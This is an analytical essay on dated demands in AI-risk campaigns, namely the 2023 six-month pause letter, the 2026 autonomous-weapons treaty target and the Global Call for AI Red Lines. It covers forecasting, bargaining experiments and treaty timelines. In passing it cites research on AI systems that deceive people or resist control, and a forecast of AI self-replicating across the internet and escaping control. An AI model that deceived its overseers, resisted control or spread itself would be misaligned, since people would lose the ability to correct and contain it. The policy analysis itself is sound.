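# Dated demands in AI advocacy campaigns and what followed when the dates passed

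## What a dated demand is

A dated demand is a public request that a named party do a named thing by a stated date or for a stated period. Since 2023, campaigners on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have addressed several to governments and to the companies that build AI systems. As of 4 December 2026, three of these demands are at different stages. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the largest AI systems, and that period ended more than three years ago. The demand for a treaty on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026 is unlikely to be met. Campaigners had hoped a conference in Geneva would start the process, but it closed on 21 November with no commitment to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The third demand is for an international agreement by 31 December on red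 lines, meaning uses or behaviours of AI that states would forbid outright.

Expiry is the passing of the stated date, whether or not anyone met the demand.

### Definitions

A duration demand asks for something to last a set time. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, immediately and for at least six months. The letter gave no calendar date, so the end date has to be counted from its publication on 22 March. Six months ran to 22 September, which the Institute marked with *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). Since six months was a minimum, this was the earliest the signatories wanted the pause to end, and they did not claim that the danger would be over by then. A duration demand can also fail well before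 its end date, for example if no laboratory stops in the first weeks.

A completion date is the day by which the addressee should have finished something. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign launched in September 2025, urges governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, and to have it operational, with robust enforcement, by then. Such a demand isn't unmet until the date passes, though meeting it may become impossible much sooner. Treaties take several steps. States first adopt a negotiating mandate, a formal decision to begin negotiating a text, and only then can they conclude a legally binding instrument, a treaty or protocol that obliges the states that join it. Treaty campaigners therefore often need one date for the mandate and a later one for the text.

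A forecast date is when someone predicts that an AI capability or harm will arrive, without asking anyone to act by then. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cite one to explain why they chose 2026. They report that experts in a 2024 Google DeepMind safety evaluation forecast that AI systems could become able to copy themselves and spread across the internet on their own as early as late 2025, with a median forecast of 2027.

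A conditional demand has a condition or trigger instead of a date. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would far surpass human abilities. The ban would stay in place until scientists broadly agree that the work can proceed safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports it. Such a demand cannot expire, but its supporters have no date on which they can say the addressee has failed.

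One document can contain more than one kind of demand. The pause letter also said that developers should build powerful AI systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. That condition has no time limit, so readers who took it seriously will think it still stands, even if others remember only the six-month pause and think the letter lapsed in September 2023.

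### Unmet demands and missed forecasts

An unmet demand shows that the addressee did not act, whereas a missed forecast shows that the speaker was wrong or unlucky. Workers who ask for a pay rise by January and do not get one have not made a false prediction. The two look much the same in a headline because in both cases somebody named a year and it passed.

How much a missed date shows about a forecaster depends on the probability they gave it. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 90% chance of happening by the end of 2027, another gives it 50%, and it hasn't happened by then. The first gave that outcome a 10% chance and the second gave it 50%, so an observer should shift their relative trust by a factor of five towards the second. The self-replication forecast has a median in 2027, so about half of the forecasts are later than that, and "as early as late 2025" describes the early edge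 of the range. The end of 2025 could therefore pass without such a system and provide almost no evidence about the forecasters' skill. People who repeat the year without the probability turn a reasonable forecast into a false one.

Issuers of demands do not attach probabilities to them, and they may fully expect a refusal. In that case, a refusal does not contradict their beliefs about AI. The Future of Life Institute read its own case this way. In *The Pause Letter*, Aguirre (2024), writing as the Institute's executive director, said that AI companies had admitted the danger but had not paused, and had if anything sped up. He is an interested party, and issuers usually prefer an account in which someone else is at fault.

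An unmet demand does reflect badly on the issuer in some cases, such as when the addressee could not have met it in the time allowed. The Future of Life Institute partly protected itself against this charge in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the letter. Its staff conceded that the governance measures on their list would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months" and claimed only that a pause could help to channel political will towards them. A fair judgement has to treat the pause and these measures separately, because laboratories could have stopped training runs within six months, but nobody could have built new regulators in that time.

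A dated demand can also rest on a forecast. Campaigners who pick a year nearly always say why it cannot be later, and the reason is usually a prediction. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urges governments to act before the "window for meaningful intervention closes". If the same campaigners ask in 2027 for the same agreement by 2028, listeners may fairly ask whether the window has closed and, if not, what the earlier warning meant. Most people will have heard the shorter warning, but the organisers' fuller explanation is easier to defend. They write that waiting longer could leave less room for effective intervention, which is a matter of degree and does not become false on 1 January.

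Finally, a demand may be addressed to a large group. The weapons talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member countries decide by consensus, as the Los Angeles Times noted, so any one of them can block a decision. Failure there proves only that at least one government objected, and the campaigners in Geneva pointed out that most countries supported work towards a new treaty.

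### The issuers and their requests

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014, works to steer powerful technologies away from extreme, large-scale risks. CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, manages the red-lines campaign with The Future Society, a civil society organisation that works on global AI governance. Stop Killer Robots' *Submission to the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs* (2023) describes the group as a coalition of civil society organisations, established in 2013, that seeks new international law on autonomous weapons. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes these as weapons that, once a person has activated them, select and attack a target without anyone approving the strike.

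Unlike the campaigners, the UN Secretary-General holds an office from which he can recommend a treaty to member states and press for it, but only states can negotiate and conclude one. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed the 2026 date in his July 2023 policy paper, *A New Agenda for Peace*. In *UN Secretary-General calls for new international law*, the Stop Killer Robots coalition welcomed his timeline as unprecedented. He repeated the date that October in a joint appeal with Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), as UN News reported in *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). He repeated it again in a video message to diplomats in May 2025. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, when his date expires.

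Other requests concern steps on the way to a treaty. In 2024 Stop Killer Robots urged states to keep to a date they had set themselves. The convention's members had asked their expert group to finish its work, preferably before the end of 2025. For 2026 the coalition asked the same states to launch negotiations (*Advocacy briefing*). Days before the Geneva conference, it joined Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch in asking for a mandate with a one-year limit (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). Guterres made the most recent dated demand on 23 November, at an AI safety summit in Barbados. He urged member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, by which time his successor will be in office (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

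| Issuer and time of issue | Addressee | Request | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, March 2023 | All AI laboratories; governments if the laboratories do not pause quickly | Pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months, starting immediately | Future of Life Institute |
| UN Secretary-General, July 2023 | UN member states | Conclude a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons | By 2026 | Stop Killer Robots |
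| UN Secretary-General and ICRC president, October 2023 | World leaders | Launch and conclude negotiations on such an instrument | By 2026 | UN News |
| Stop Killer Robots, 2024 | States in the convention's expert group | Complete the group's work on an instrument | Preferably before the end of 2025 | Stop Killer Robots |
| CeSIA, The Future Society and signatories, September 2025 | Governments | Reach an operational agreement on AI red lines, with enforcement | By the end of 2026 | *Global Call for AI Red Lines* |
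| Stop Killer Robots, 2026 | States party to the convention | Adopt a mandate to negotiate on autonomous weapons | November 2026 | Stop Killer Robots |
| Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots, November 2026 | States party to the convention | Adopt a mandate to negotiate a new protocol | At the conference of 16–20 November 2026, with one year to negotiate | Human Rights Watch |
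| UN Secretary-General, November 2026 | UN member states | Develop a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight | Within a year | Xinhua |

### Four questions to ask of each case

Judging whether the addressee did what the issuer asked requires the original wording, because later versions of a demand can differ. In 2023, Guterres and Spoljaric asked for negotiations that would be finished by 2026. In August 2026 they said that negotiations "must begin now", as quoted in The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). By November, an Associated Press story carried by the Los Angeles Times described 2026 as Guterres's deadline for starting negotiations. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, kept to the original meaning. Anews reported her as saying that he had wanted an instrument negotiated and concluded by the end of 2026. An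 opening session in December would therefore meet the deadline as the Associated Press described it, but not the original demand.

The Barbados demand already has the same problem, because news reports differ on what Guterres asked for. Xinhua reports that he urged states to develop a framework within a year, while dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* quotes him calling on them to "begin discussions" on one. A single meeting would meet the second request, so in November 2027 two careful observers could disagree about whether states had done what he asked.

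An addressee that did not do what was demanded may still have done something weaker. This is easy to judge too generously, because some related event will nearly always have taken place and the issuer can present it as progress. Steps that the issuer named in advance are a better standard. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* named two for the end of 2026: a UN General Assembly resolution that welcomes red lines and invites negotiations, or a joint statement in which ministers from willing states launch negotiations on a treaty. Either would fall well short of an operational agreement with enforcement, but an outsider could check whether it had happened.

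To judge whether the demand changed what people discussed, we need some idea of what they would have discussed without it. In September 2023 the Future of Life Institute credited its letter with starting the global conversation about AI risk, and listed congressional hearings and White House meetings that had followed. But GPT-4 came out in the same month as the letter and would have alarmed legislators anyway. A third party's explicit use of the demand is better evidence than a sequence of dates. As an example, the Institute said in its FAQs that UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, had used the letter to press its member states for faster progress on AI ethics. This is the Institute's own account, but a reader could check it against UNESCO's statements.

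Credibility is how far an audience believes a source and acts on what it says. It differs from attention, because a campaign can fill the newspapers while fewer readers believe it, and from political success, because legislators may trust an adviser and still vote the other way. Press coverage and a failed treaty therefore cannot show whether the issuer of a demand lost credibility. That requires evidence about the same audience before and after the date.

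The best-known way a source might lose credibility is the false-alarm effect, in which people respond less to a warning after earlier warnings from the same source did not come true. The effect concerns predictions. It is less clear whether people also respond less after a demand goes unmet, because the issuer may have said nothing false. The answer probably differs between audiences. A diplomat who sat through the Geneva talks knows which governments objected, but someone who remembers only a warning and a year may well count the treaty date as another failed prediction.

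## How campaigns choose their dates

The date in a demand usually comes from a forecast of when the danger will arrive, the calendar of meetings at which officials could act, the time a sympathetic leader has left in office, or a preference for round numbers. Most campaigns combine several of these. When they lead to different dates, organisers may ask for something to be finished by December even though their own timetable only starts it in December. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* is a useful example because its organisers answer "Why 2026?" in a published FAQ.

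### The forecast behind the red-lines date

The organisers start with risks they believe are already emerging. They cite research on biological misuse and on AI systems that deceive people or resist control, and they note that in 2025 Anthropic rated the biological risk of its newest models as medium and OpenAI rated that of its own as high. They then argue that AI systems may soon program better than any human, which would speed up AI development. Finally, they cite the Google DeepMind forecast of self-replication, which has a range starting in late 2025 and a median of 2027. They conclude that delay would make cross-border harm more likely and leave less room to intervene.

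Only the replication forecast contains dates, and neither of them is 2026. The organisers do not explain how they got from the forecast to their deadline, but they probably chose the end of 2026 because it is the last year-end before the median forecast date. An agreement by the end of 2025 would have come before nearly all the forecast dates, but it would have left governments only three months to reach it. An agreement at the end of 2027 would have had roughly even odds of coming too late.

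A median forecast of 2027 for self-replicating systems is a good reason to hurry but a weak reason to choose the end of 2026 in particular. Suppose, for illustration, that forecasters put the chance that such systems exist at 10% by the end of 2025, 35% by the end of 2026, 55% by the end of 2027 and 70% by the end of 2028. An agreement that was working at the end of 2026 would then have a 65% chance of coming first. The chance would fall to 45% if the agreement took a year longer, and to 30% if it took two. The largest drop in this example, 25 points, is between the end of 2025 and the end of 2026, and the organisers had to accept it because they launched so late in 2025.

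The organisers' summary also leaves out how many experts made the forecast, how far they disagreed and, most importantly, what would have counted as replication. A forecast attached to a safety evaluation may concern performance on the evaluation's own test tasks, which a system could pass without being able to survive on the open internet. The median would then be a prediction about test performance, and campaigners would need a further argument to show that a window is closing.

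Self-replication is also only one of the organisers' example red lines. Others include social scoring, mass surveillance and AI systems that pass themselves off as human. People can already use AI in these ways, so the forecast has no bearing on when governments should forbid them. Surveillance is a reason to act soon because it is doing harm now, but that reason would be just as strong in 2027.

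### Calendars, terms of office and round numbers

The diplomatic calendar explains the choice of 2026 better than the forecast does. The campaign began on 22 September 2025, as governments were gathering for the UN General Assembly, according to *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The organisers then suggested using meetings already planned for 2026. States could endorse a first set of red lines at the AI summit in India in February, and a UN dialogue in Geneva in July could produce a document defining them. The General Assembly resolution or ministerial statement would follow by December.

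The calendar leads only to the start of negotiations, whereas the forecast implies a need for a working agreement by the same month. Descriptions of the campaign vary accordingly. The OECD post describes the goal as an "international political agreement". The introduction to *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*, an interview published by the global civil society alliance CIVICUS, refers to binding safeguards by 2026. The interviewee, Gabriel Wang of AI4NGO, speaks more loosely of a deadline for "meaningful international action".

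It is harder to tell when a term of office determined the date, because few people announce that they chose a date to suit their own career. Guterres's 2026 date for a weapons treaty coincides with the end of his term, but the five-yearly conference that reviews the weapons convention was also due that year, which would be reason enough. A leader's last year may also be a poor target. *Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining* presents a model in which political capital is highest just after an election and falls as the next one approaches, and in which an upcoming election produces gridlock. The UN chooses its Secretary-General differently, but the incentive is similar, because a government that dislikes his proposal can wait for him to leave.

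When other considerations leave the date open, campaigns choose a round number. Nothing about AI changes on 31 December, and Guterres's new request for a framework "within a year" would make as much sense with ten months or fourteen. The pause letter's six months was also a round figure. People remember such dates and repeat them correctly, which a campaign with hundreds of signatories needs. But round numbers look arbitrary, and campaigns can rarely give a good answer when an opponent asks why the deadline is in December and not March.

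### What a date is meant to do

Campaigners want a date first of all to force a decision. Ministers and chief executives can postpone an undated request indefinitely without refusing it, and most would rather do that than say no. Once the request has a date, their staff have to put it on an agenda or at least prepare a response for the day. Wang makes the related point that the red-lines deadline conveys urgency.

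A date also helps allies coordinate without consulting each other. An organisation that wants to publish a legal analysis, a government that might sponsor a resolution and a donor deciding on a grant can all work backwards from the same month. Dates help the press too, because reporters need an occasion for a story and can plan for an anniversary or an expiry. The Future of Life Institute, for example, marked the end of its six months with a new call for regulation.

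Finally, when a deadline passes unmet, it makes inaction visible in a way that an undated demand cannot. Campaigners benefit from this only if they are willing to announce that they did not get what they wanted. This purpose also conflicts with the others, because a date meant to force a decision should be close, but campaigners can fairly accuse the addressee of failing only if it had enough time to act.

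### The deadline effect in bargaining experiments

The belief that dates force decisions has experimental support, although the experiments used deadlines that left both sides with nothing if they had not agreed in time. Alvin Roth and his collaborators ran these experiments in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and Crawford (2013) describes them in *Behavioural Economics*. Pairs of people at separate computer terminals bargained over 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave its holder a 1% chance of a cash prize, typically $5 for one player and $20 for the other. The players could send messages and make binding offers at any time while a clock on the screen counted down.

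When each player knew only their own prize, nearly every pair that agreed split the tickets evenly. When both knew both prizes, the $5 player could argue for equal expected winnings, which would give that player 80 tickets and the other 20, so that each expected to win $4. The agreements gave the $5 player roughly 65 tickets on average, about halfway between an even split and equal expected winnings.

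Between 8% and 33% of pairs, depending on the experimental conditions, failed to agree before the deadline and lost everything. Crawford reports that this happened most often when both players knew enough to appeal to more than one standard of fairness, or when they were unsure what the other knew. Almost any division would have left these pairs better off. Governments that bargain over AI have far more standards to appeal to and know less about one another, so even a severe deadline could leave them without an agreement.

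Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker (1988) found that a large share of agreements in bargaining experiments came in the last moments before the deadline. The terms varied with the prizes and with what players knew about them, but the rush at the end appeared under most conditions. Economists call this the deadline effect. Yildiz (2004), in *Optimism, Deadline Effect, and Stochastic Deadlines*, notes that unions and employers often settle just before a strike is due, and that litigants settle just before trial.

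Yildiz explains the delay by over-optimism. Suppose two people have to divide a dollar, and whoever makes the last offer before the deadline can keep nearly all of it, because the other person would rather take a few cents than nothing. If each believes that they have a 75% chance of making that offer, each expects about 75 cents. Between them they expect $1.50 from a single dollar, so no division today can satisfy both unless waiting would destroy at least a third of the value. In the model, they wait whenever

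e^(−rd) × (1 + y) > 1,

where d is the time until the deadline, r is the rate at which delay reduces the value, and y is the amount by which their two probabilities add up to more than 1 (here 0.5). At the last moment one of them makes an offer and the other accepts. Since y cannot be more than 1, the two may lose up to half the value by waiting.

All of this depends on the rule that players get nothing after the deadline. If the pair could keep bargaining past it, anyone who refused the last offer would lose only a little time, so nobody would have to accept a few cents, and the final minute would be like any other. Yildiz mentions Roth and Ockenfels's (2002) comparison of online auctions, which fits this account. The deadline effect appeared on eBay, where auctions closed at a fixed time, but not on Amazon, where a bid in the last ten minutes could keep the auction open.

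Campaigners' dates almost never carry a penalty for missing them. If governments have no agreement on red lines on 31 December 2026, they can continue the same discussion on 1 January, and they will have suffered at most some embarrassment for refusing to concede. The laboratory participants all preferred a deal to no deal, but a government that opposes any treaty gets what it wants when the date passes without one. Even a deadline that ended the talks would not persuade such a government to sign, and might encourage it to stall.

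The danger itself may also work as a deadline. Yildiz shows that the deadline effect disappears when nobody knows exactly when bargaining will end, provided the parties have many chances to agree and their relative strength changes quickly. Waiting for the last moment is then too risky, so they settle at once. If AI systems could escape control at some unknown time in the next few years, as many signatories of the red-lines call believe, governments are already in this position and should agree as soon as possible. A campaign that names 31 December draws their attention away from this danger to a fixed date that carries hardly any penalty. Campaigns can still reasonably name dates, because most governments do not appear to share the signatories' forecasts, and those that don't will feel no pressure from the uncertain deadline. The model is also simpler than diplomacy, as it has only two parties,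 who both lose if they fail to agree. Yildiz accepts that some delay may remain when there are many parties.

### The Mine Ban Treaty

Governments have sometimes met demanding deadlines, and the best-known case is the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. In May 1996, states finished revising the landmine rules of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but they needed consensus and could agree only on restrictions. Canada then invited governments that wanted a complete ban to a strategy conference in Ottawa. As the conference closed on 5 October 1996, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised most of the delegations by asking them to return by December 1997 to sign a treaty that nobody had yet negotiated.

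Austria supplied a draft, and governments worked on it in Vienna, Bonn and Brussels before adopting the final text in Oslo on 18 September 1997. The Oslo rules allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority, so no single government could block the text. The United States took part and asked for exceptions, including one for mines in Korea, but the other delegations refused and it did not join. Russia, China, India and Pakistan also stayed out. On 3 and 4 December, 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa. It reached the 40 ratifications it needed in September 1998 and entered into force on 1 March 1999.

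Axworthy's date had several advantages that most campaigners' dates lack. As a minister, he could book the hall, invite the guests and hold the ceremony with whoever came. A government that held back could not stop the treaty and would lose its chance to shape the text. That loss was small for the United States, which accepted it, but it seems to have been enough to persuade many hesitant governments to take part. Canada also did not need every government to sign. If Axworthy had asked for a treaty with all the major military powers by December 1997, the date would have passed without one.

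The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cites the landmine treaty as proof that middle powers and civil society can produce binding rules even when the largest military powers refuse to join. The treaty does show this, but its value as a precedent depends on the red line. Many of the states that joined had mines in the ground or in storage, so their compliance saved lives. Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's most capable AI systems, so a ban on self-replicating systems that left out both countries would miss the developers most likely to create one. Members could still bar non-compliant systems from their markets, which might influence companies that want to sell there but would not affect systems used only inside a company. The precedent is stronger for uses such as social scoring, which each government can forbid at home.

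### Months from call to treaty

The red-lines organisers gave governments 15 months and 9 days, from 22 September 2025 to 31 December 2026. Four of the treaties they cite as precedents provide a comparison. For each treaty, the count starts when a government or group of states asked for it or set up the negotiations, and the months are rounded.

| Treaty | Start of the count | Opened for signature | Entered into force |
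|---|---|---|---|
| Mine Ban Treaty | Canada's invitation, 5 October 1996 | 3 December 1997 (14 months) | 1 March 1999 (29 months) |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances | States request a protocol on chlorofluorocarbons, 22 March 1985 | 16 September 1987 (30 months) | 1 January 1989 (45 months) |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | UN General Assembly convenes negotiations, 23 December 2016 | 20 September 2017 (9 months) | 22 January 2021 (49 months) |
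| High Seas Treaty | UN General Assembly convenes negotiations, 24 December 2017 | 20 September 2023 (69 months) | 17 January 2026 (97 months) |

Two of the four treaties were open for signature within 15 months, so the red-lines date was not absurd for a signed text. None was in force that soon. The organisers asked for red lines that are operational and enforced, which for a treaty means at least entry into force. The Mine Ban Treaty entered into force fastest, and a red-lines treaty that moved at the same speed would do so in February 2028.

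Readers of the FAQ could easily miss this gap and may think treaties are completed in a single year, because the organisers give only one year for each treaty. That year does not always mark the same step. For the Chemical Weapons Convention they give 1997, when it entered into force, although states began signing it in January 1993. For the Mine Ban Treaty they also give 1997, but that is when it was signed.

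The two fast treaties also went ahead without the states that had the most to give up. No nuclear-armed state took part in negotiating the nuclear ban, and the largest military powers did not sign the landmine treaty. The Montreal Protocol took twice as long as the landmine treaty to reach signature, but the United States, a leading producer of the chemicals it controls, signed on the first day. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a campaign with 15 months available may have to choose between a quick agreement and one that includes the most important countries.

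Even these figures probably make the red-lines timetable look more achievable than it is. The organisers chose their precedents to show that cooperation is possible, so the list leaves out negotiations that failed. The counts also begin late in each process. Campaigners founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992, more than five years before the signing in Ottawa. The red-lines call resembles that founding more than Axworthy's invitation, because no government had offered to host a signing. The organisers can reply that they were also building on earlier work. In 2024, for instance, leading AI companies promised at a summit in Seoul to define the risks they would treat as intolerable.

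The timetable looks easier to meet if the demand is for a political agreement, as the OECD post describes it, because governments can adopt one without waiting for ratifications. But such an agreement can still take years. The UN Declaration on Human Cloning, which the organisers also cite, began in December 2001 as an attempt to write a binding convention. States could not agree on how much to ban, and in March 2005, after 39 months, the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration by a divided vote. A non-binding declaration on AI could meet the demand as the OECD post words it, but it would not provide the "robust enforcement mechanisms" that the call itself requires by the same day.

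## The six-month pause requested in March 2023

The demand failed in the sense that no leading laboratory agreed to the pause the Future of Life Institute's open letter asked for, and no government imposed one. But if its chief executive's public statements were accurate, OpenAI held off training GPT-5 for most of the period, and many signatories had never expected anyone to stop.

### The request

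The signatories addressed "all AI labs", but the request affected only those able to train a system more powerful than GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute called these labs "a very small pool of actors". The signatories asked them to stop such training immediately for at least six months. The labs could keep selling their existing systems and continue other research. The pause had to be "public and verifiable" and include all the key developers. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. The signatories did not define "quickly" or name a government.

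During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit and oversee. The protocols were to ensure that any system following them was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", a standard that nobody then knew how to meet. Developers were also to help policymakers speed up work on AI regulators, the tracking of large computing clusters, watermarks for synthetic content, auditing, liability for harm, public funding for safety research, and institutions that could cope with economic and political disruption. But the central request did not make the end of the pause depend on any of this, so a laboratory could have met it by waiting six months and then going back to training without writing any protocols.

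The Future of Life Institute quoted OpenAI's statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit the growth of computing power used for new models. The institute replied, "We agree. That point is now." OpenAI had already accepted the measures in principle, so it could object only to the timing.

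The letter does not explain why the pause should last six months. The closest reason is in the FAQs, where the Future of Life Institute's staff argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. That would explain why the pause was not much longer, but not why it was six months instead of three or nine. The figure can't have come from an estimate of how long the work would take, since the staff admitted that much of it would take longer. In a newsletter on 31 March, the Institute gave its key message as "Our societies need time to adapt", which would justify a pause of several years. Most likely the drafters wanted a period long enough to sound serious and short enough for a company to consider, and added "at least" so that they could ask for more.

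The letter is dated 22 March, but the public learned of it a week later. Fortune (2023) reported it on 29 March, when it had more than 1,100 signatories. Someone had broken the embargo on social media, and pranksters had added false names before the Institute was ready to check them. The list had 27,565 names by 5 May and 31,810 by August 2026, so nearly nine in ten signatories joined in the first six weeks. The signatories included Elon Musk and two of the best-known scientists in the field, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture, signed, but the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not.

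### Objections and replies

Critics asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. The Institute replied that most researchers accept the computation used in training as a good proxy for a system's power, so the pause could apply to training runs above some threshold. This is sensible in principle, but OpenAI had not disclosed how much computation GPT-4 took. The Institute noted in its own newsletter that OpenAI's report departed from the norm by omitting such details. Outsiders could only guess at the threshold, so OpenAI's competitors could not have known whether their next model would exceed it.

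Verifying a pause was harder still. Someone would have had to monitor the large computing clusters, and in March 2023 nobody outside the companies did. The Institute wanted governments to build a tracking system but expected this to take more than six months. A verifiable pause therefore required a system that the pause was supposed to give people time to build. The laboratories could still have publicly promised to pause and relied on leaks and departing staff to expose anyone who broke the promise.

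The Institute conceded that six months was too short for regulation, as described earlier, but its "central hope" for the companies was narrower. It wanted them to stop racing and agree on how to proceed more safely. Six months was probably enough for that. In July 2023, less than four months after the letter became public, seven companies agreed on voluntary safety commitments with the White House, without pausing. Anthony Aguirre, the Institute's executive director, dismissed these commitments as "not nearly up to the task", according to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't*.

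Many people feared that a pause would help rivals, above all China. The Institute answered that six months was too short for anyone to catch up and that nobody "wins" by building a powerful system they cannot control. The first answer holds only if the pause ends on time. The signatories had asked for *at least* six months, and the protocols they wanted could have taken years, long enough for a country that kept going to catch up. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, gave a different answer that September in an interview, *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023). He called the problem overhyped, because China had restrained its technology companies more than the United States had and the Communist Party would be terrified of a company that might overthrow it with a superintelligence. His argument would apply to a pause of any length, but it depends on a guess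 about how Chinese leaders think.

Other critics thought the letter distracted people from harm that AI was already doing. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) cites an essay that Kapoor and Narayanan published on 29 March, with a title criticising the letter's focus on "sci-fi AI dangers" and its neglect of "real risks". The Institute's staff replied that they also worried about discrimination, misinformation and lost jobs, that they had supported rules against such harms in the United States and Europe, and that nobody has to choose between the two sets of concerns. People can hold both sets of concerns, but it is harder to pursue both sets of demands. A halt to the training of more powerful systems would have done nothing for people whom existing systems were harming, and a legislature that spent its time on a pause would have had less time to help them.

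Critics also accused the signatories of helping AI companies by exaggerating what language models could do. The Institute admitted that it might be wrong about how soon AI would match people at almost any task, but argued that the consequences would be profound if it was right. When sceptics doubted that scientists would ever stop voluntarily, the Institute pointed to research on recombinant DNA, which biologists had halted before they met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 to agree on safety rules. That halt also lasted less than a year, so it is quite a good precedent for the length of the requested pause. But most of those biologists worked at universities, and they were not racing to sell a product.

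### What the laboratories trained and released

OpenAI was the most important addressee because it had built GPT-4. In April 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. On 16 May he told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI was not training "what will be GPT-5" and had no plans to start in the next six months.

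Gary Marcus, a signatory who had testified beside Altman, noticed that this sounded like what the letter had asked for. Marcus, a psychologist at New York University and a persistent critic of language models, wrote in *Six months after the Pause letter, AI is still erratic* that GPT-5 was essentially the only thing the letter, read carefully, proposed to pause. GPT-5 now seemed to be on pause, he wrote, if he had understood Altman correctly. He did not think the letter was the cause. He guessed that OpenAI had run preliminary tests, decided that the system would fall short of expectations, and chosen not to spend perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars on it until the company had better ideas.

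Altman's testimony supports Marcus's view that OpenAI was not complying with the letter. When a senator asked about the proposed moratorium, Altman said that the letter framed the matter wrongly and that what mattered was audits, outside testing and safety standards. He described the company's plans but did not promise to keep to them. No one outside OpenAI could check his statement, and because the company decides which model to call GPT-5, it could have trained other large systems without making the statement false. In November 2023 he told the Financial Times that OpenAI was working on GPT-5.

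Google was probably training a system more powerful than GPT-4 within seven weeks of the letter. At its developer conference on 10 May, it released a language model called PaLM 2 and announced that it was already training a successor, Gemini. When Google released Gemini in December, it reported that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most of the benchmarks it had used.

Other releases in those months attracted more notice but broke the letter's terms less clearly, if at all. In July, Anthropic released Claude 2 and Meta released Llama 2, but few observers ranked either above GPT-4. The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous "AI pause letter" still thinks a pause is needed* (2023) found no serious plans for a pause and mentioned, besides Gemini, OpenAI's new image generator DALL-E 3 and its planned visual upgrades for GPT-4. Neither OpenAI product required a more powerful language model. Gizmodo's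 *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI?* (2023) judged that the supposed pause had been "more like a firing gun", and said that Meta and Amazon had poured resources into the race. This seems a fair description of the industry's mood. Musk himself announced a new AI company, xAI, in July. But the signatories had asked laboratories to stop training the next generation of systems, and the number of new products in a half-year is weak evidence of whether they did, since a company may finish training a model many months before releasing it.

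The letter may also have made some developers a little more careful. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist who signed it, told Struckman and Kupiec that it gave companies cover for being cautious and that he thought they had slowed down. He added that nobody could know how fast they would have gone otherwise.

### What the signatories expected

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two MIT students, asked early signatories why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred whose addresses were public and nearly every early signatory at MIT. Their 143 emails brought 37 responses (26%). They interviewed 21 signatories in person and collected the other responses through online forms, which asked, among other things, what outcome people had wanted and whether they believed a moratorium would happen. The contributors ranged from retired academics to company heads, and the interviewees lived on five continents.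 The study was coursework and was not peer reviewed, and Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge its tiny sample and "unabashed sampling bias".

Almost none of the contributors had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, said he did not believe any signatory had expected one. Some did not want one. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist, considered both the request and the reasons for it wrong, and Moshe Vardi of Rice University "disagreed with almost every line". One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. Most contributors did not share the fear of catastrophe expressed in the letter and worried more about misinformation, lost jobs and the concentration of power. Others did support the pause on its merits, including James Koppel, a software researcher, who thought systems more powerful than GPT-4 were too dangerous to develop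 at all.

The signatories all believed that AI was moving too fast, and they signed to alert others to this. Some wanted to give developers an excuse to be careful. Others, such as the roboticist Alan Winfield, were thinking of governments. Winfield said that a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would. Many hoped to reach the public. Joe Kwon, an AI researcher, said he would be happy if the letter drew attention to the risks and to proposed regulations "even if the moratorium failed".

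These answers need some discounting. Most of the interviews were in late April and early May, after a month in which no laboratory had stopped, and few people like to admit that they had expected something that now looked naive. People who had signed with reservations may also have been more eager to explain themselves than those who fully agreed with the letter. Still, the interviews came long before the six months were up, so they are better evidence than anything the signatories said in September. Kwon's remark shows that at least one signatory had decided by April to judge the letter by its side effects.

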